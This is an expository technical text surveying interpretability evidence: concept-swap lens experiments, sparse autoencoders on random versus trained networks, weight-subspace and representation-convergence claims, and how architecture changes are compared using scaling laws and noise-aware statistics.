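One prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider". The researchers measured how far each activation pointed along the "spider" and "ant" directions, swapped the two amounts, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, swapping the intermediate concept with a randomly chosen one of the same kind. The answer changed as predicted in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and in 54% for Haiku 4.5.

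The "spider" direction might have contained some of the answer "8". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, so the model seems to have used "spider" before it worked out the number of legs.

They also built a vector for each hidden concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept. They split each vector into a part that a few lens directions could describe and a remainder. The first part held only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it produced the predicted answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder produced the predicted answer in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers held the concept's lens directions at their original values.

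The swaps affected some tasks but not others. When the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", it identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens therefore misses whatever the model uses to keep writing in the right language.

It also works unevenly. In a test with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, a swap gave the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when its strength was doubled. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The basic lens covers only concepts that fit into a single token, and its readings in the first third of the model are mostly noise.

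Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models, but Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

### Readable features in networks that learned nothing

If sparse autoencoders find what a network has learned, they should find much less in a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

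| Version | Inner weights | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Step 0 | the actual starting weights | the actual starting weights |
| Re-randomised | noise with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | the same kind of noise |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | the same kind of noise | trained |
| Noise input | trained | new noise every time a token occurs |

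They trained TopK autoencoders on each version, with 32 active latents per token, and scored 100 latents from each autoencoder. In their main test, a language model gets a latent's description and some passages with marked tokens, and predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. The score is the probability that the language model rates a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

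In the largest model, the trained and random versions got overlapping scores. Only the noise-input version scored close to chance. Random versions of the smallest model scored lower than the trained version, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Reconstruction measures didn't clearly separate trained networks from random ones either. Another common measure is how well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. It can't be used here because a random network can't predict text.

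The latents themselves were different. In one re-randomised model, a latent responded to "Stark" in Starkville, the company name Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The language model described it as responding to nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something. In a step-0 model, another latent responded to "trainers", whether the word meant tennis coaches, simulators or Asics shoes. Both latents detect a particular token regardless of its meaning.

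Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely a latent's activity is spread over different tokens. A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose with depth in trained models, but in random ones it tended to be lower and didn't show the same rise.

High entropy alone isn't evidence of learning, because the noise-input version had the highest entropy. Its latents responded to many tokens with nothing in common. Unlike the random models, the trained models had some latents that responded to many different tokens and also had descriptions that predicted their responses well. In random models, the more tokens a latent responded to, the worse its description usually was.

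### Why text survives random layers

A random layer scrambles the directions but can leave the pattern of active features intact. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where the columns of D are feature directions and z shows which features are present. A random matrix W turns this into

Wx = (WD)z

The directions are now the columns of WD, but z is the same. An autoencoder trained on the output can therefore find the same features, as long as W doesn't push their directions too close together. In a transformer, the residual stream also helps because it carries each token's code past the random blocks.

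Each occurrence of "small" starts with the same embedding, so even a random network responds to it similarly each time, and an autoencoder can find a latent for it. The noise-input version scores low because it gives the token a new random vector at every occurrence.

Nonlinear functions may add to the effect. When Heap and colleagues passed unstructured Gaussian data through a random two-layer ReLU network, an autoencoder could describe the output with fewer active latents than it needed for the input. They do not determine how much of their result comes from the text and how much from the random layers.

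Some tests do distinguish trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues point to a 2024 experiment in which autoencoders found far more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. They suggest that language is a special case because many of its concepts are rare and have their own word, whereas a chess concept such as a knight fork may not be rare. Anthropic researchers also found in 2023 that automatic scores separated a trained one-layer language model from a random one.

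### Random dictionaries for a trained network

Korznikov and colleagues kept the network trained and made part of the autoencoder random, but they first tested ordinary autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. Each activation had 100 numbers and was a sum of about 20 out of 3,200 features, some of which were much more common than others. All four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them found only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the TopK design found 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, while the BatchTopK design found only three features but still explained about 67% of the variance. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well without finding the right features.

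They then turned to real activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and compared fully trained autoencoders with three restricted kinds:

- *Frozen decoder:* the dictionary directions stay random, and only the rest learns.
- *Frozen encoder:* the directions that determine when each latent responds stay random.
- *Soft-frozen decoder:* each dictionary direction may move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

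Besides reconstruction, they measured two skills. In sparse probing, a simple classifier has to recognise a concept, such as a programming language, from the single most useful latent. In causal editing, researchers transfer latents from one token to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. These are the results for BatchTopK autoencoders in the middle of Gemma-2-2B:

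| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen autoencoder also nearly matched the fully trained one in the automatic score for descriptions, with 0.88 against 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that random baselines match trained autoencoders, but this relies on picking the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline matched the fully trained version on all of them. Across 30 comparisons, the fully trained version was significantly better at reconstruction every time, at sparse probing 21 times and at causal editing 20 times.

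The baseline with the best editing score is also the least random. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, so training can turn it by up to 37°. The result could be a mixture of 0.8 parts random start and 0.6 parts real feature. Its cosine similarity with that feature would then be 0.6, while a random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any random start having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a given feature is below 10^−315. That rules out a close match by luck, but training could still have produced a partial match.

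Their case is stronger for sparse probing. A dictionary of entirely random directions scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for a trained one. The dictionary has 73,728 latents, so some of them will track almost any concept by chance, and the test picks the one that tracks it best. The editing test has a similar weakness because it trains a mask to choose which latents to transfer, which can make up for a poor dictionary.

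A concept may be spread over a group of latents, in which case testing single latents underrates a trained dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues therefore repeated the probing test with the best five latents. In the Gemma layer above, accuracy rose to 0.85 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.80 for the best baseline. They consider this gap small, though the baseline made about a third more mistakes. They also argue that groups are little help to researchers who want to label and change latents one at a time.

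Neither team claims that sparse autoencoders find nothing real. Heap and colleagues say only that a high average score doesn't prove the features are real, and Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing the tests rather than judging the method.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results from using sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, and announced that the team would give research on them a lower priority. In detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, a simple classifier that read the raw activations did better than one that read the autoencoder's latents, especially on prompts unlike the training data. Latents can be genuine features and still be less useful than the raw activations, because the autoencoder's reconstruction leaves out some of the information.

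### Useful networks with random weights inside

Training can also produce a useful network without changing its inner weights. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), Zhong and Andreas kept the inner weights of transformers at their random starting values. They trained only the matrices that turn tokens into lists of numbers and those that turn the final list back into tokens. These networks learned modular arithmetic, ordinary addition, bracket matching and some aspects of writing text.

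The random weights already compute an enormous number of functions, and training makes one of them useful by finding suitable codes for the tokens. Hidden neuron A in the toy network started with the random weights (0.5, −0.2, 0.1). It outputs 1 for a token with the code (2, 0, 0) and 0 for a token with the code (−2, 0, 0). Training can therefore turn A into a detector for the first token by learning these codes, without changing A's weights. A wide random layer has thousands of neurons that training can use in this way.

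For modular addition, the learned embeddings placed the numbers on a circle, as in the fully trained network that Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed. A circle in the embeddings therefore doesn't show that training built the rest of the circuit.

In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2020) gave each connection in a random image network a score and used only the connections with the highest scores. Training changed the scores, and therefore which connections were used, but every weight kept its random starting value. In a Wide ResNet-50, they found a subnetwork that was smaller than a ResNet-34 but classified ImageNet photographs as accurately as a normally trained ResNet-34.

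This is possible because there are so many ways to choose which connections to keep. Twenty random numbers between −1 and 1 have about a million subsets, and at least one subset will usually add up to within 0.0001 of a target such as 0.54. Several random connections can stand in for one precise weight in much the same way. The choice of connections holds what the network learned, while the remaining weights keep the random values they had before training began.

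### What counts as learned structure

To show that training produced some structure, researchers need to find that it differs from what the same method finds in a random network, and that changing it affects the output as they predicted. Either result alone can mislead. An intervention can do great damage even in layers that never learned anything, as in the image network with frozen random layers. The entropy of latents differs between trained and random Pythia models, but this doesn't show that the trained models use those latents.

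The spider experiment meets the second condition well, because a random disturbance would be unlikely to produce exactly the number of legs on an ant. It also mostly meets the first, because an untrained model has no information about how many legs a spider has. But the experiment doesn't show which weights store that information. A similar swap might work in one of Zhong and Andreas's transformers, where everything between the embeddings and the output is random. To claim that a particular layer learned something, researchers would also have to replace that layer's weights with random ones and repeat the measurement.

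The random weights should have the same overall size as the trained ones. In the larger models Heap and colleagues tested, random weights matched to the trained ones gave results closer to the trained model's than the starting weights did. They suspect this is because weights change in size during training. A researcher who compares the trained model only with its starting weights could therefore mistake a change in size for learned structure.

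## Regularities that recur across separately trained networks

Random noise differs from one training run to the next, so if several networks trained from different seeds all show the same pattern, its cause must be something the runs had in common, such as the data, the task or the architecture. The comparison has to ignore arbitrary differences, such as the order of the neurons, which could hide a real match. The runs also have to be separate from the start, because two copies of one trained network would still match after a little further training as a result of the training they shared.

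### Shared directions in the weights

In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) compared more than 1,200 models. They claim that networks with the same architecture learn within the same few directions in each layer, regardless of their training data and random starting weights.

In the simplest version of their method, they take one layer, stack the rows of its weight matrix from every model into a tall table, and subtract the average row. A singular value decomposition then shows how many directions are needed to describe the rows. For example, the rows (2, 1), (4, 2) and (−6, −3) average to zero and are all multiples of (2, 1), so one direction describes them all. If a few directions are enough to describe the rows from hundreds of models, researchers can store each model as a short list of coefficients, rebuild its weights from them and check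 whether it still works.

The largest test used 500 adapters for Mistral-7B, each trained on a different language task. An adapter is a pair of narrow matrices whose product adjusts one of the model's weight matrices, while the model's own weights stay frozen. In every layer, most of the variance lay in 16 or fewer directions. Kaushik and colleagues also rebuilt the adapters for nine tasks using directions found in other adapters. The rebuilt adapters scored 72.3 on a measure of overlap with the correct text when the directions came from 450 other adapters, but 55.8 when they came from only 50. The original adapters scored 73.7.

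A few directions also held most of the variance in about 500 vision transformers, which classify images, and in 50 LLaMA3-8B models. Vision transformers rebuilt from 16 directions reached 94.1% accuracy, compared with 94.4% for the originals. Models left out of the table reached 87.8% when rebuilt, compared with 91.3% for the originals.

However, most of these models share a base model with others of the same type. All 500 adapters modify Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. The paper describes the vision transformers as having varied initializations, but its list labels them as fine-tuned and names a single released model, vit-base-patch16-224. The paper also describes the LLaMA models as fine-tuned.

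Fine-tuning often changes weights only slightly. If a parent's weights have a typical size of 0.05 and fine-tuning changes them by 0.001, the changes make up about 0.04% of the total squared size, and 500 models fine-tuned from that parent are nearly identical to it. Subtracting an average row leaves most of the parent's matrix in the data, so the parent's strong directions dominate the result. Another version of the method subtracts the average matrix, which is close to the parent, but adds it back when rebuilding a model. In both versions, the shared parent could explain much of the match.

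The parent model influences the adapters even though they don't contain its weights, because gradient steps depend on a layer's inputs, which here come from the same frozen model. Some of the shared directions may therefore reflect Mistral's activations rather than a general property of the architecture.

Separately trained networks are harder to compare in this way, because the seventh input of a layer in one network needn't correspond to the seventh in another. Kaushik and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only the small filters inside each layer of nine ResNet-50 image networks, trained from scratch on different datasets. A 3 by 3 filter has nine weights, and its top left weight applies to the top left of an image patch in every network. They rebuilt each of five networks from directions found in the other eight, keeping enough directions to cover 80% of the variance. The rebuilt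 networks averaged 77.9% accuracy, compared with 81.0% for the originals.

This result reflects a real regularity. The researchers went on to adjust about 2.1 million coefficients in this setting. A ResNet-50 has about 1.26 million 3 by 3 filters, so each needed fewer than two directions on average, while random filters would need eight of the nine to cover 80%. But this may simply be because neighbouring points in an image are usually alike, so training tends to change neighbouring weights in similar ways. The shared directions also leave out which neurons each filter connects, and much of what a network learns lies in those connections. Kaushik and colleagues consider this collection too small for a good estimate and treat it as a stress test.

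### Writing a recurring pattern in by hand

In *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, Trockman and Kolter (2023) tested whether a pattern from trained weights is useful in a new network. Transformers are hard to train on small datasets, so people usually start from a large trained model. Trockman and Kolter looked for the reason in the weights of such models, mainly vision transformers. They found patterns in two matrix products that don't depend on arbitrary coordinates. The product of the query and key matrices was often close to the identity matrix, and the product of the value and output matrices was close to the negative of the identity.

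The identity pattern makes a token attend to similar tokens, and the negative pattern then subtracts their content from the token's own. If a token's list is (3, 1) and the tokens it attends to average (2, 1), an exact negative identity leaves (1, 0), the difference between the two.

Trockman and Kolter used a simple formula to write both patterns into new networks before training. The networks trained faster, and their final accuracy rose by more than 5% on CIFAR-10 and more than 4% on ImageNet. *Mimetic Initialization of MLPs* (2026) extends the approach to networks without attention.

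Shared ancestry can't explain these gains, because the new networks inherited only the pattern, not the trained weights. The gains show that the pattern helps a network learn, but they don't prove that a finished network needs it, since the pattern may help only by making the early steps of training easier.

### A law connecting weights and gradients

Researchers have also looked for formulas that trained weights obey. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed the neural feature ansatz. An ansatz is an educated guess at a formula, which researchers then test. For the first layer, it is

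WᵀW ∝ (1/n) Σ ∇f(xₚ) ∇f(xₚ)ᵀ

- W is the first layer's weight matrix, with one row per neuron. WᵀW has a row and a column for every input, and its diagonal adds up the squared weights attached to each input. Reordering the neurons doesn't change it.
- xₚ is one of n training examples, and Σ adds up the results for all of them.
- ∇f(xₚ) lists how fast the network's output f would rise if each input grew a little. The gradient used in training is different, because it measures the effect of changing the weights.
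- ∇f ∇fᵀ is the outer product, a table of all products of two entries from that list. For the list (3, 1), its rows are (9, 3) and (3, 1).
- ∝ means that the two sides are equal apart from a constant factor.

The formula implies that a network's largest weights go to the inputs that affect its output most. For a deeper layer, the researchers use the same formula with that layer's inputs.

The researchers trained networks to recognise features such as smiles and neckties in photographs of faces. On four of these tasks, the correlation between the two sides ranged from 0.970 to 0.998 for the first layer. On 121 tabular datasets, networks with five hidden layers had median correlations above 0.85. They started the first layer near zero and subtracted the starting weights from the final ones, so the initial noise had little influence.

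The formula also helped the researchers find a mistake in a lipstick detector, which relied more on the eyes than the lips. The network was 90.8% accurate, but its largest first-layer weights were on the pixels around the eyes. Its accuracy fell by 3.7 percentage points when the researchers gave every face the same lips, and by 27.2 points when they replaced the eyes.

Some agreement between the two sides is automatic. The input reaches the output only through W, so if W maps an input direction to zero, that direction is missing from both sides. The two sides can therefore agree closely even in an untrained network. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, measured a cosine similarity of 0.915 before training and 1.000 afterwards in a network with five linear layers.

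For that comparison, they raised the right-hand side to the power of 1/5, because the correct power depends on the network's depth. Suppose each layer doubles a number. With two layers, the output rises four times as fast as the input. The right-hand side is then 4² = 16, while WᵀW is 2² = 4, so the formula needs a square root. With three layers, the right-hand side is 8² = 64, so the formula needs a cube root. Tansley and colleagues proved that the power is 1/L for linear networks with L layers if the gradient steps are tiny and the layers start in balance. With weight decay, unbalanced networks approach the same result over time.

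They also showed that the ansatz can fail in a network with ReLU. Their example computes ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), where each input is positive half the time, independently of the other. W is the identity matrix, so WᵀW is too. The matrix on the right-hand side has diagonal entries of 1/2 and off-diagonal entries of 1/4, because both inputs are positive a quarter of the time. No power of this matrix is a multiple of the identity, as the ansatz would require.

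Yet the correlation between the two tables is exactly 1. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used Pearson correlation, which ignores a constant added to every entry, and here the right-hand side is a quarter of the identity matrix with 1/4 added to every entry. Their high correlations therefore don't prove that the two sides are proportional.

*Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) uses a square root and cosine similarity, which is affected by such a constant. It reports that the similarity is typically high but below 1, and depends on the starting weights, architecture, data and training procedure. Simon and colleagues list the ansatz among the field's "simple empirical laws" and compare these to laws of physics such as Hooke's law, which is also approximate and fails when a spring stretches too far.

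### Do different models see the same similarities?

Researchers can also compare what networks compute, even when the networks have different architectures and data. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as vision and language models grow, the distances between data points in their representations become more alike. They suggest that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and they name the idea after Plato's concept of an ideal reality.

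Their main measure is how many nearest neighbours two models share. A vision model processes 1,024 pictures and a language model processes their captions. For each picture, the researchers find the ten other pictures with the most similar activations in the vision model, and for its caption, the ten other captions with the most similar activations in the language model. If three of those captions belong to three of those pictures, the score is 0.3. They average this score over all pictures. Unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01. The measure compares each model's activations only with others from the same model, so rotating them doesn't change the score.

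Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that model size alone can raise many similarity scores. One common measure, linear CKA, is the cosine similarity between two tables, one per model, of how similar the model's activations are for each pair of inputs. For pure noise, its average is roughly d/(d + n), where n is the number of inputs and d is the number of activations per input. With 1,024 inputs, two models whose activations were pure noise would score about 0.11 if d were 128 and about 0.80 if d were 4,096. Real activations vary mainly along fewer directions, so their chance score is lower, but it still grows with d.

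Depth has a similar effect because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a lucky match, and two 32-layer models give 1,024.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues randomly reassigned the captions to different pictures and repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. They did this many times and took the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceeded, τ, as the new zero:

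corrected score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ)

Scores below τ count as zero. If the real score is 0.30 and τ is 0.20, the corrected score is 0.125. Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and measured how closely similarity followed the language model's ability:

| Measure | What has to match | Correlation before correction | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | similarities between all pairs of inputs | 0.86 | 0.45 |
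| Procrustes distance | the whole arrangement, apart from rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | the ten closest inputs | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

More capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are close to each other, but Gröger and colleagues found no such agreement on how close they are. Their version, the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, is a much weaker claim than the original, though they present it as a refinement because models with identical distances would also have identical neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the theoretical argument of Huh and colleagues implies matching distances, which the nearest-neighbour score doesn't measure.

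The result for neighbours also depends on the size of the sample. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the comparison with up to a million pictures and found that agreement rose less clearly with language ability. One possible reason is that models agree on broad categories but disagree about finer details. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten closest matches to a dog may just be other animals, while among a million they may be dogs of the same breed in the same pose.

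*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes the claim that only local neighbourhoods converge. It found growing agreement in how the whole set of inputs links together, but this agreement also weakened when distances had to match more closely.

### A common cause can still be unreadable

Recurrence is good evidence of a common cause, but the cause may not be something the networks learned. Shuffling captions tests only whether two models' activations are related at all. Two untrained vision models given the same pictures could pass the same test, because random layers tend to keep similar inputs similar. This effect is less likely to explain a match between pictures and captions, and it doesn't explain why the match improves as language models get better.

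A pattern can recur across networks and still be hard to interpret. Radhakrishnan and colleagues could see that their lipstick detector relied on the eyes because the inputs to its first layer are pixels. In deeper layers, the same formula only connects activations, and researchers still have to work out what those mean. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet interpret the shared directions they found. A nearest-neighbour score of 0.3 shows that two models group some of the same pictures together, but not whether they do so because of the animals, the colours or the background.

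## How researchers choose an architecture

Researchers test a design change by training networks with and without it and comparing their loss. Full-size training runs cost too much for this, so researchers compare small models and extrapolate to full size.

### From a proposal to an adopted change

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one version of the procedure. Beam is an open-weight language model from the company Reflection. Most of its layers have 256 alternative feedforward blocks, called experts, and send each token through only eight of them. This design, a mixture of experts, gives Beam 501 billion parameters, of which each token uses 23.4 billion. These are its active parameters. Reflection's researchers test a change in five steps:

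1. Train the current design at several sizes, from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, with the same number of training tokens per active parameter.
2. Fit a scaling law to the results, which is a curve that predicts loss from training compute (the number of arithmetic operations).
3. Train the changed design at the same sizes, and use the curve to work out how much compute the old design would have needed for the same loss.
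4. Accept the change if it saves compute reliably across sizes, keeps training stable and doesn't lower scores on downstream tests, such as sets of exam questions.
5. From time to time, combine many proposals and train the next larger size. If the loss matches the prediction, this model becomes the new baseline.

The last step can catch changes that help separately but interfere with one another.

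Small models take little compute to train because compute grows with parameters times tokens. If tokens grow in step with parameters, compute grows with the square of model size. A model with 0.5 billion active parameters therefore takes about 1/2,200 as much compute to train as Beam, and one with 6 billion takes about 1/15. Models below 0.5 billion would take even less, but Reflection's researchers learned little from them.

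A small run can also mislead because it needs less data. Beam's training repeated some of its sources several times, while a small model could train only on fresh text. A change that works well only with fresh text would look better than it should. The researchers therefore shrank each source for the small runs, so that those runs repeated it about as often as the final run did. Beam's final loss matched the prediction from the smaller models, which supports extrapolating the recipe as a whole but doesn't confirm each change in it.

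### A gain stated as saved compute

The scaling law that Reflection's researchers fit is

L = aC^b + c

where L is the loss, C is the compute and a, b and c are fitted numbers. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much compute the model got, and L − c is the reducible loss. If a changed model reaches a loss of L with compute C, its compute-equivalent gain is

gain = (1/C) × ((L − c)/a)^(1/b)

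This is the compute the old design would have needed, divided by the compute the new one used.

Suppose the compute exponent b is −0.05 and a change cuts the reducible loss by 1%, from 1.00 to 0.99. The old design would need (1/0.99)^20 = 1.22 times as much compute to reach the same loss. If the irreducible loss c is 1.70, the total loss has fallen only from 2.70 to 2.69, which is easy to dismiss in a table of results.

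The same arithmetic magnifies noise, so with this exponent a random 0.25% difference in reducible loss looks like a 5% gain or loss in compute. Reflection's researchers ignore compute differences smaller than 5%, because a different random seed or sample of test data could produce them.

The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) gives as its main result that the new language model is 1.74 times as compute-efficient as OLMo-3. If reducible loss scales with compute to the power −0.05, that gain would require reducing it by only 2.7%. The report also compares designs with and without a set of extra connections between layers. Adding them to a model with about a billion parameters lowered the loss by 0.032 and raised the training compute by 0.05%.

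Researchers compare architectures at several model sizes because a change that helps a small model may not help a larger one. If a change saves 20% of compute in a small model, 10% in a medium one and 5% in a larger one, it will probably save no compute in the final model.

### The best of 30 useless changes

Two runs of the same design end with slightly different losses because the random seed changes the starting weights and often the order of the data. Let σ be the standard deviation of the final loss across such runs. If a team tries 30 changes that do nothing, the best will on average look 2.04σ better than the baseline. A researcher who saw only that run might calculate that chance would produce a result this good about one time in 50, and conclude that the change worked. With 100 useless changes, the best will on average look about 2.5σ better.

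The simplest safeguard is to train the winner again with new seeds and leave the first run out of the average. A useless change will then fall back to the baseline's level. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 changes in a model with 1.2 billion parameters and scored each on 12 sets of questions. The best was Softpick, which sets weak attention shares to exactly zero, and it kept its lead when retrained. It scored 49.2% in its first run and 49.1% and 49.3% in two more, while three baseline runs scored between 48.2% and 48.5%.

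Another safeguard is a stricter threshold. Six of the 19 changes beat the baseline by more than 2σ. Zhao and colleagues then applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Only Softpick and HybridNorm, a different arrangement of the normalization steps, still passed. But the team had estimated σ from just three baseline runs and treated it as exact. Allowing for the uncertainty in that estimate raises HybridNorm's p-value before correction from 0.0014 to about 0.11, which would not be significant even for a single test.

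A team can also get a false winner by trying more settings for its own design than for the baseline. If it tries 30 learning rates for its design and one for the baseline, it has again picked the best of 30 results, and has probably given its design better settings too. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping all general training settings fixed, but this favours the baseline, because earlier researchers had already found settings that suited it.

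### Gated feedforward units

The feedforward blocks in most language models come from a comparison of this kind. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared ordinary blocks with several gated ones, including SwiGLU, the kind that Llama-2 uses. For a token's list x, the two compute:

- ordinary: W₂ max(0, W₁x)
- SwiGLU: W₂ (Swish(Wx) ⊗ Vx)

The symbol ⊗ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and Swish(z) = z/(1 + e^−z) is a smooth function similar to ReLU. If one neuron's gate sum is 2 and its other sum is 3, the neuron outputs Swish(2) × 3 ≈ 1.76 × 3 = 5.28.

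At the same width, its third matrix would have given the gated block an unfair advantage. Shazeer therefore reduced the number of hidden neurons from 3,072 to 2,048. With lists of 768 numbers, both versions have 4.7 million weights per block. These are the losses on held-out text:

| Feedforward block | After 65,536 steps | After 524,288 steps |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no gate | 1.997 | 1.677 |
| Swish, no gate | 1.994 | 1.683 |
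| Gate without a nonlinear function | 1.960 | 1.648 |
| SwiGLU | 1.944 | 1.636 |
| GEGLU (gate with GELU, another smooth function) | 1.942 | 1.633 |

Shazeer repeated the shorter runs four times, and their standard deviations ranged from 0.003 to 0.010. The gated blocks' lead is much too large to explain by picking the luckiest of seven alternatives. In the longer training run, Swish without multiplication brought no improvement, while multiplication without any nonlinear function produced roughly two thirds of GEGLU's gain.

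This comparison shows which part of the design helped, but not why multiplication helps. Shazeer offered no explanation and wrote, "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood and proposes one.

Gated blocks are now standard. Beam's experts use one called SwiGLU, and Zhao and colleagues chose it for their baseline because it is part of the design that the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models share. One of the 19 changes they tested replaced SwiGLU with an ungated block that squares the output of ReLU and has the same number of parameters. At 1.2 billion parameters, the replacement scored half a point higher. The difference was not statistically significant after correcting for 19 tests, but it gives no evidence that SwiGLU is the best available choice.

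### Most published changes did not carry over

Researchers usually test a change in their own code, against their own baseline. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues reimplemented more than 40 published changes in one codebase at Google. Their baseline was a transformer with 223 million parameters. They kept the hyperparameters fixed with few exceptions, and repeated a shortened version of each run five times to measure noise. They tested the models on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation.

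Most changes brought no meaningful improvement. The ones that helped were mostly small changes, such as gated feedforward blocks, changes that made the model larger or slower, or changes that came from the codebase the researchers were using. This last group suggests that some gains depend on unreported details of the code.

A bug in the rebuilt versions could have had the same effect. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct. The fixed hyperparameters are a more serious concern. The researchers examined this for one technique, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Trying 25 configurations lowered its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, but the ordinary transformer had reached 2.182 after the same number of steps.

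That is one design out of more than 40. Narang and colleagues also argue that a useful change should work without retuning. This is a reasonable requirement if the change is meant to be easy to adopt, but a company about to spend millions on a training run would gladly retune its model to save a fifth of the compute. Their results show that few published changes help when added to someone else's system without retuning, but not how many would help after careful tuning.

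Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer changes and larger models, and reached a similar conclusion. But their results at 3 billion parameters are more encouraging than their title suggests. HybridNorm failed to train with any of three seeds, but the other seven promising changes they tried all beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points. These gains are more than four times the noise they had measured in the smaller model. They trained only one baseline at this size, so a very unlucky baseline run could have made all seven look better.

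The best of the seven combined GeGLU with normalized queries and keys. At 1.2 billion parameters, its lead had been within the noise. So a small test can reject a useful change, as well as accept a useless one.

Zhao and colleagues also warn against relying on loss. Sigmoid attention, which doesn't require a token's attention shares to add up to 1, raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered the average score by 16 points. The warning is sound, but the increase in loss is more significant than it looks. With the exponent of −0.05 from the earlier example, the baseline could reach the same loss with less than 63% of the compute, so a team that measured improvements by the compute they save would have rejected the change based on loss alone.

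### Thirty versions of gated attention

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, ran a much larger comparison for Alibaba's Qwen models. They added a gate to the attention block in over 30 versions. The gate multiplies a result Y by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token's list X:

Y′ = Y ⊙ sigmoid(XW)

If an attention head outputs (2, −1) and the gate is (0.9, 0.1), the block passes on (1.8, −0.1). The researchers tried gates at five places, with separate or shared gates for each head, and with addition instead of multiplication. Here are some of the results for a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, 2.5 billion of them active, after training on 400 billion tokens:

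| Change | Added parameters (millions) | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.026 | 58.8 |
| Four more experts | 400 | 5.964 | 58.8 |
| Gate for every number in each head's output | 201 | 5.761 | 60.8 |
| One gate per head | 1.6 | 5.792 | 60.1 |
| Gate after the output matrix | 100 | 6.017 | 59.4 |

The second row controls for model size. Four extra experts added twice as many parameters as the best gate did, but improved perplexity less than a quarter as much. The table gives one result per version with no noise estimate, so the small differences between the best gates may be noise. Their improvement over the baseline is less likely to be chance, because several related versions show it.

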